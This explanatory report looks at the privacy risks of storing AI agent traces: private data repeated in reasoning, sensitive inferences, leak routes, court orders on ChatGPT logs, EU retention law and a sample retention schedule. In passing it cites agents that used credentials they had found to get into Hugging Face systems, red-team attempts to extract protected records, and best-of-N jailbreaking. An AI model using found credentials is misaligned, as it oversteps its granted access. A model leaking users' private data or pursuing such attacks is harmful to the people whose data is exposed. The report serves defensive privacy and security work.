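Details such as a customer's name, address and order help the invented retailer settle a complaint, but they can also harm the customer if a stranger reads them. They enter the trace through the customer's messages and the tool results. If the trace includes the agent's reasoning, it also contains more copies of these details and sometimes the agent's own inferences about the customer.

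### How sensitive data gets into the reasoning

Suppose a customer writes that she has moved out of her husband's house and wants her parcel sent to a new address. The agent may answer only that it has saved the new address, but in its reasoning it may write out both addresses to compare them and infer that she is getting divorced. If the warehouse system returns an error message with a password in it, the agent may also copy the password into its reasoning while it works out what went wrong.

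Models often repeat private data they have read in the course of their reasoning. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 samples of reasoning that contained private data. In about three quarters of the leaks, the model had written down a single detail, such as the user's age while deciding whether to reveal it. Another 16.5% involved several details.

In a test by Green and colleagues, telling models to keep personal data out of their reasoning did little to stop them from including it. The researchers gave eight open reasoning models an invented user profile with 26 details, such as age and health conditions, and a task such as booking a restaurant table. Each model had to decide whether to share one of the details. The models were told to write placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning, but they still used real data in 19% to 78% of cases. The model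 that used placeholders most often did so in only about 5% of cases.

The researchers also lengthened the reasoning of three of the models from 175 tokens to 1,050. Inappropriate disclosures in the answers fell by about 10 percentage points, but private data appeared about 12 points more often in the reasoning, which made the traces riskier to store.

### Leaks that the answer doesn't show

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) reports a similar difference between answers and reasoning in newer models. In each test, the model acted as an assistant for an organisation such as a hospital or a tax office. Its instructions contained three invented personal records and a rule to disclose each one only to the person it concerned. A logged-in user tried to get someone else's data, for example by giving a wrong social security number and asking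 the model to correct it. The study used 90 scenarios with seven requests each, in six languages.

Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies (those in which the reasoning finished within the length limit) contained protected data only in the reasoning. A check of the answers alone would have counted all of these replies as safe. For Qwen3 8B, a small open model, turning reasoning on reduced the share of replies with protected data in the answer from 55% to 42%. But 65% of its replies then contained protected data in the answer, the reasoning or both, so stored traces that included the reasoning would have held more leaks than before.

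Reasoning did not always make answers safer. With Apertus 8B, it raised the share of answers that leaked protected data from 69% to 79%. Counting leaks in either the reasoning or the answer, 87% of that model's replies contained protected data, compared with 3% for Gemma 4 31B. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce leaks there for any model, so switching models will probably help an operator more than rewording the instructions.

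Most of these rates would probably be lower with ordinary customers, because the test requests were attempts to extract data. But Olmo 3 7B Think also repeated protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. If the retailer's agent has several customers' records in its context, one customer's question about delivery times could leave another customer's address in the trace.

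### Conclusions drawn from harmless facts

An agent can also produce sensitive information by combining tool results that are individually harmless. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that prepares an employee's expense report. A bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch, the contacts list the lunch guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete clauses. The agent concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and says so in a report to the employee's manager.

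Qiao and colleagues wrote 1,000 invented tasks of this kind and ran them on four models with reasoning turned on. They then checked the answers and the reasoning separately for the sensitive conclusion:

| Where the conclusion appeared | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both the reasoning and the answer | 2,855 |
| Only the reasoning | 440 |
| Only the answer | 402 |
| Neither | 303 |

In 11% of runs, the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning. Deleting the reasoning would have removed it from those traces, but not from the 3,257 in which the answer also revealed it. A careful reader could still reach the same conclusion from the tool results. The researchers designed every task to make such a conclusion possible, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

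Operators will find such conclusions hard to detect in stored traces. A search for account numbers and dates of birth will not find a sentence about someone's plans to change jobs. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, even a refusal could reveal information. When a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people who had one, but for only 25% of those who didn't. For most of the other people without a diagnosis, it answered with a plain "no".

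### What anonymising the reasoning costs

Green and colleagues also tried replacing every private value in each model's finished reasoning with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer. On average, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by 3.1 percentage points. But the share of appropriate details that the models passed on fell by 8.1 points. A model might refuse to give a doctor's office the patient's age.

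The effect of replacing personal details in the reasoning with placeholders varied a lot between models. R1-Llama-70B went from sharing 85% of the appropriate details to 70%, while DeepSeek-R1 went from 61% to 66%. Green and colleagues think the placeholders made most models less likely to share anything. Anonymising the reasoning didn't make answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B any more private, because these models took personal details from the original prompt instead.

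The agent becomes less useful because it reads the altered reasoning before it answers. If the retailer only wants to make its stored traces safer, it can replace the values after the run, which won't change the customer's answer. But complaints then become harder to investigate. If a parcel went to the wrong house and the same placeholder replaced both the correct and the wrong address, an investigator can't tell from the trace where the mistake happened.

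### How traces get out

The most obvious way for stored traces to leak is through a breach or a misconfiguration. An intruder might steal an employee's password, or an engineer might leave the database open to the internet. If the traces contain working passwords or keys, an intruder can use them to get into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face with credentials they had found.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI warned that keeping logs longer, especially deleted chats, would create new data breach risks. OpenAI was resisting publishers' demands for its logs, so it had an interest in stressing this risk. Its argument is still sound, because a breach can't expose traces that have already been erased.

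Staff and contractors may also see traces, because sampling approved actions and checking for false blocks both require someone to read what customers wrote. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) reports on a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed on 16 September, alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The reported filing does not establish that this happened, but the retailer could face a similar complaint if it hired an outside firm to review its agent's actions without telling customers.

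Developers sometimes publish logs of agent runs to share their research or report a fault. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials from 315,320 hidden reasoning blocks in public repositories. Developers can't read these blocks to check them for sensitive data, so they should delete the blocks before publishing a log.

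An agent can also reveal stored reasoning to a user, because some software keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation, where the model can read it again. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing a protected record after the first turn and then asking the model what it had found. In conversations where only the first turn's reasoning had contained protected data, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated some of that data in 8 of 57, and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. Most of the other models never did. Starting a new session for each request prevents this leak if the software doesn't carry over the old reasoning, and it also saves storage.

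### The court orders on ChatGPT logs

A court can order an operator to keep its records and to hand them over. OpenAI received both orders in the copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* filed in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission, and they wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence.

Zerotech Blog's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025) dates the preservation order to 13 May 2025. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order required it to keep even deleted chats from the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. The order also covered most customers who build their own software on OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions,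 or customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose text OpenAI never stores.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end it, and TechRound reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed the order on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it already held, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI said in an October update that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the user data it still held from April to September 2025. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 could therefore still exist months later.

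The publishers also asked to read 120 million of the logged conversations and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He found that users' privacy had enough protection because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted the use of the material.

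OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company complied after a process intended to remove or mask private information, and that Anthropic was willing to produce five million user conversations in another lawsuit. Removing names and account numbers helps, but a detailed description of a rare illness in a small town may still identify its author.

ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 9 July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding datasets and logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accuse the company of deleting conversations. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI denied violating the preservation order and opposed the penalties, which could prevent it from using the 20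 million conversations in its defence. On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

In a separate case, a court has ordered that a user's ChatGPT conversations be made largely public. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed one of her accounts in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police. The provincial government and victims' families are suing the company. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. She let the company withhold only weapon-making instructions and one name, and set the public filing for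 8 December.

OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a US law on stored messages, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The conversations are important evidence of how ChatGPT responded to a user in distress, and the families' case would be harder to make if OpenAI had deleted them.

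Smaller companies may face similar demands. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* says that parties in trade-secret cases may request each other's prompt histories and outputs. It also describes a February 2026 ruling that legal privilege did not cover documents a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool, partly because the tool's privacy policy allowed the provider to collect and use what people typed. The retailer should therefore assume that an opposing lawyer may read any trace it keeps.

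### A simple way to compare exposure

An operator can compare ways of storing traces with a short formula:

expected sensitive traces leaked per year = traces held × sensitive share × yearly chance of a leak

The retailer's agent produces 10,000 traces a day, so keeping each one for 180 days means storing 1.8 million at a time. Suppose that 8% of them contain something sensitive, or 5% if the retailer doesn't store the reasoning, and that the storage system has a 1% chance of leaking each year. All three percentages are invented.

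| Retention period | Reasoning stored? | Traces held | Sensitive traces held | Expected number leaked per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Yes | 1.8 million | 144,000 | 1,440 |
| 90 days | Yes | 0.9 million | 72,000 | 720 |
| 180 days | No | 1.8 million | 90,000 | 900 |
| 90 days | No | 0.9 million | 45,000 | 450 |

Halving the retention period halves the expected number of leaked traces. With these figures, a shorter period helps more than leaving out the reasoning, and investigators still have the reasoning for recent runs.

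The yearly chance of a leak is uncertain, but it doesn't affect how the options rank when they share the same store. If the chance were 3% instead of 1%, every figure in the last column would triple. The operator needs a realistic estimate only when weighing exposure against something else, such as the value of being able to investigate old complaints.

The expected number is an average over many years. In most years nothing leaks, but in a bad year all 144,000 sensitive traces may leak at once. Keeping traces for less time reduces the harm in a bad year but doesn't make one less likely.

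The retailer can estimate the share of traces that contain something sensitive by having someone read a random sample. If 32 of 400 do, the share is 8%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That person should look for names, numbers, inferences and other customers' data.

The calculation assumes that the leak happens all at once. If an intruder stayed in the system for a year and copied each new trace as it arrived, the leak would expose 545 days of traces with the longer retention period and 455 days with the shorter one. Halving the retention period would then reduce the exposure by only 17%, so the retailer would gain more from detecting the intruder sooner.

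Extra copies and court orders to preserve records also increase exposure. If the retailer halved its retention period but copied every trace to a second system with the same chance of leaking, the expected number would return to 1,440. If a court order stopped all deletion for 136 days, the same length of time that OpenAI had to keep new logs, the 0.9 million stored traces would grow to 2.26 million.

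The formula also counts every sensitive trace equally, although a leaked diagnosis can do far more harm than a leaked order number. The retailer can run the calculation separately for each kind of data and judge each result by the harm that data could do. Passwords in the oldest traces are the most likely to have been changed, which makes them useless to a thief. Halving the retention period may therefore reduce the harm from leaked passwords by less than half. A diagnosis usually stays sensitive however old the trace is, so for health data the harm falls by the full half.

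## How long to keep traces and who may read them

Deleting traces sooner reduces what a leak can expose, but an operator isn't always free to choose when to delete them. European law requires some AI logs to be kept for a minimum period and restricts how long anyone may keep personal data. The company that supplies the model may also keep its own copy of each request.

### Two European laws with opposite aims

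Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for six months or more, depending on the system's purpose. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

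Suppose a software company sells an employer an agent that screens job applicants. The company must keep the logs stored on its servers, and the employer must keep the logs stored in its personnel system. An employer that builds the agent itself may have both duties. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

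The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Its data minimisation principle limits personal data to what the purpose requires. Its storage limitation principle lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so each operator has to justify its own.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to. Article 19 applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, and the GDPR allows processing that a legal duty requires. An operator can probably satisfy both by keeping the required log for six months and including as little personal data as possible. A guide by the software vendor Flux Point Studios recommends this and also suggests replacing names with pseudonyms.

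The fictional retailer's customer-service agent is probably not high-risk, so the AI Act sets no minimum retention period for its traces. But if the retailer serves European customers, it has to justify how long it keeps them.

### Whether logs must include reasoning

Article 12 requires a record of events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. A tool call, a blocked action or a reviewer's refusal is clearly an event. The article doesn't mention reasoning, and it is much less clear whether the text a model writes before a tool call counts as an event.

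The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification: the time of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The list doesn't include reasoning text, so the most natural reading is that an operator can comply without storing it.

However, an authority could argue that reasoning helps to identify a risk, because investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed the agents' reasoning to learn what the agents were trying to do. Courts haven't ruled on this because the duty doesn't apply yet.

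An operator can write down which fields make up its Article 12 log and store the model's reasoning separately, with a shorter retention period. If it mixes the two, an authority could treat the six-month minimum as applying to the reasoning too. Some model suppliers hide the reasoning from their customers. Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control, so a company can hardly be at fault for not keeping text it never received.

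### What model suppliers keep

Each request to a hosted model can create a second copy of its data outside the operator's own store. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes abuse monitoring logs, which the supplier uses to look for misuse, from application state, which is data that a feature has to store to work.

Suppliers keep data for abuse monitoring for different lengths of time. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

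| Service | Usual period | Flagged content | Option to have nothing stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 years | By agreement, but restricted for the most capable models |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | By approval, which OpenAI can withdraw for particular models and customers |
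| Gemini Developer API | 55 days | No separate period given | By approval for each project |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Only flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |

Anthropic's terms are not entirely consistent. Its help article describes automatic deletion within 30 days, while its *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. A customer for whom the difference matters should have the retention period written into its contract.

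The option to have nothing stored, usually called "zero data retention", also has exceptions. At Anthropic, it doesn't cover flagged content, batch jobs (kept for 29 days) or uploaded files (kept until they expire or the customer deletes them). According to Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, a customer whose agent uses Google Search to support its answers can't turn off 30 days of storage. US law requires suppliers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review whatever the customer has agreed.

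The period can also depend on where the customer buys the model. Google Cloud keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days for models it calls "Advanced AI", which include Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Customers can avoid this only if the model's developer approves an exemption.

### The dispute over the most capable models

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that business customers had already negotiated. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

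Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies keeping traces on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each version has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%. A check that examines each request alone would stop nearly all of them but could not detect that they were part of one attack. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be even harder to recognise, because each step may look like ordinary work.

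The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a supplier must keep readable text. A count of flagged requests per account would reveal the 300 attempts, and it needs only classifier scores. Text matters more for slow campaigns whose individual requests are never flagged, but a 30-day window may be too short for those. The supplier would never hold more than a third of a three-month campaign at once. Anthropic's explanation gives no count of attacks that only stored conversations revealed, so outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the exposure.

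Customers objected because many have promised their own clients that nobody else will hold the data. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule "a big unforced error". In August, OpenAI announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer stores the content on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert, but not the text.

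Anthropic then announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is available, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. Retention for 30 days remains the default, so the CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change.

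OpenAI also reserves the right to refuse zero retention for specific models and customers. In one arrangement, it keeps encrypted content that staff can review only if the law requires it. In another, for severe risks, staff may read content that the classifiers flag.

Both companies now accept that checks covering several requests require someone to keep the text for a while. They disagree with their critics mainly about who holds it and who may read it. Storing the text with the customer suits a bank whose employee misuses a model, because the bank can investigate. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because the supplier then has only an alert while the attacker holds the evidence. A breach of the customer's storage would still expose the same conversations, and the customer has to pay for and secure that storage.

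Investigators have another reason to want longer retention periods: people often discover harm late. Privacy advocates can reply that this argument could justify any retention period, because an even older trace might always turn out to be useful. An operator can make the choice more concrete by measuring how long after its own runs people ask questions about them.

### A retention schedule

The first step is to separate metadata (such as times, tool names and status codes) from content (what people and the model wrote). At the retailer, an action log that also holds order numbers and refund amounts takes up about 0.2 GB a day, and staff can use it to answer many complaints. The retailer can keep this log longer than the messages, although it is still personal data if it identifies a customer.

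The operator then sets a period for each class. Suppose the retailer needs a trace for 20 complaints a day, and that 90% of complaints arrive within 30 days of the run, 98% within 90 days and 99% within 180. With the invented 8% share of sensitive traces from the exposure calculation, the options compare as follows:

| Change in retention period | Extra complaints it can trace per year | Extra sensitive traces held |
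|---|---|---|
| From 30 to 90 days | 584 | 48,000 |
| From 90 to 180 days | 73 | 72,000 |

For each extra sensitive trace it holds, the retailer can settle about twelve times as many complaints with the first extension as with the second. It would therefore be reasonable to stop at 90 days. A schedule on that basis could be:

| Class | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Action log, including approvals | 1 year | Late disputes, trends in errors |
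| Messages, answers and tool results | 90 days | Complaints |
| Reasoning | 30 days | Finding recent faults |
| Full traces of confirmed incidents | Until the case closes | Investigation |
| Passwords and keys | Never stored | None |

Deleting the reasoning after 30 days reduces the number of sensitive traces from 72,000 to 54,000, if removing it lowers the share of traces that are sensitive from 8% to 5%. For a high-risk system, the action log would also have to be kept for the six-month minimum.

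Flagged runs need a longer retention period, but an automatic flag alone shouldn't trigger it. At auto mode's false-block rate, about 770 of the retailer's runs a day contain a blocked action. Keeping all of them for a year would add about 212,000 traces to the 900,000 it holds at 90 days, and nearly all of the flagged runs would be harmless. If a person reviewed the flags and confirmed one in twenty, keeping only the confirmed runs for a year would add about 11,000. The same concern applies to Anthropic, which keeps flagged content for two years instead of the usual 30 days. If its classifier produces many false alarms, it keeps some harmless conversations for two years as well.

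A legal hold suspends deletion of material that a court or an opposing party may need. The deletion software should check for holds before it removes anything, and each hold should name the accounts, dates and types of data it covers. The order on ChatGPT's logs shows how broad a hold can become. Someone should be responsible for each hold and review it regularly, or the software may keep the data for years after the case ends.

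Finally, the operator has to test that deletion works. It can create a few fake traces containing a unique phrase, wait until they expire, and search for the phrase everywhere a copy might be, including the trace store, the search index, the logging service, test datasets, reviewers' downloads and the model supplier's file storage. Default settings can keep copies longer than the operator expects. For example, Anthropic's compliance service, which lets companies monitor their employees' use of Claude, stores transcripts of local Claude Code sessions for six years unless the company has set a finite period. Traces that a customer exports to another monitoring service are subject to that service's rules.

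Backups usually can't be edited, so the operator has to add their lifetime to the retention period. If the retailer keeps backups for 35 days, a trace with a 90-day period can survive for 125 days. Staff who restore an old backup must run the deletions again, or expired traces will return.

### What each protection costs

The retailer can make the remaining traces safer in several ways, which differ in how much an investigator can still learn:

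| Protection | Main cost | Can staff still reconstruct an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting personal details before storage | Computing, and lost evidence | Often not, if the incident turns on a deleted detail |
| Replacing each detail with its own consistent code | The above computing, and a secret key to protect | Usually |
| Encryption | Managing keys, slower searches | Yes, while the keys exist |
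| Access limits and access logs | Staff time, slower investigations | Yes |
| Storing content only with consent | Missing traces | Only the actions, for people who refuse |

Consistent codes let an investigator see that two addresses differ without reading either one, whereas a single placeholder makes a right and a wrong address look alike. The software should compute the codes with a secret key. Without one, a thief could run every possible order number through the same calculation and match the results to the codes. Codes don't hide conclusions written in ordinary sentences, such as the agent's guess that a customer is getting divorced.

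Encryption protects against a stolen disk or backup, but not against an intruder who uses an employee's account, because the system decrypts the traces for anyone with permission. The retailer can also use encryption to delete data from backups. If it encrypts each day's traces with a separate key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable. The software must first re-encrypt confirmed incidents under another key to keep them. With a key for each trace, the retailer could also erase one customer's data on request, but it would have to manage 900,000 keys instead of 90.

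Customers should check whether their own encryption keys cover the supplier's copy of the traces. Google Cloud allows customer-managed keys elsewhere but doesn't use them for its abuse monitoring logs.

Access to traces should depend on why someone needs to read them. At the retailer, support staff might be allowed to open only traces linked to an open complaint, while searching all traces would need a second person's approval. Outside reviewers could receive coded copies. Anthropic describes similar limits for data from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can read the data, normally after an automatic flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. A log doesn't prevent misuse by itself, so someone has to read it. An employee trying to steal data would probably notice that someone checks. If the retailer's staff open 100 traces a day, checking five of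 them against the complaint numbers takes ten minutes at two minutes each.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets scientists use AI coding agents on shared computers. The system always sends usage figures, such as token counts and the duration of tool calls, to a central collector. It sends prompts, responses and tool arguments there only if the user has opted in. The introductory tour asks users to make that choice, with no answer selected in advance.

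The software attaches the user's choice to every span, the record of one step in a trace. The collector removes the content from any trace that doesn't carry consent. This second check matters when a user withdraws consent while an agent is running, because the agent may keep using the old settings and sending text that the collector must not store. If the software can't read the setting, it defaults to refusal.

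The opt-in design costs little to run, but it leaves gaps in the evidence. If half of users opt in, independently of one another, an investigator who needs three particular users' conversations has a one-in-eight chance of finding all three. A user who plans to misuse the agent is also unlikely to consent. Thareja and colleagues reduce this problem by running every agent under its user's identity, so the scheduler's records still link each job to a user. An investigator can learn from those records which jobs ran, but not whether the user or the agent submitted them, and not always why.

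Consent is a good condition for optional uses, such as improving the agent with customers' conversations, but not for logs that the law requires or that the retailer needs to investigate fraud, because the people whose records matter most could refuse. For those logs, the retailer should instead tell customers what it keeps, keep it for a short time, and strictly limit who may read it.
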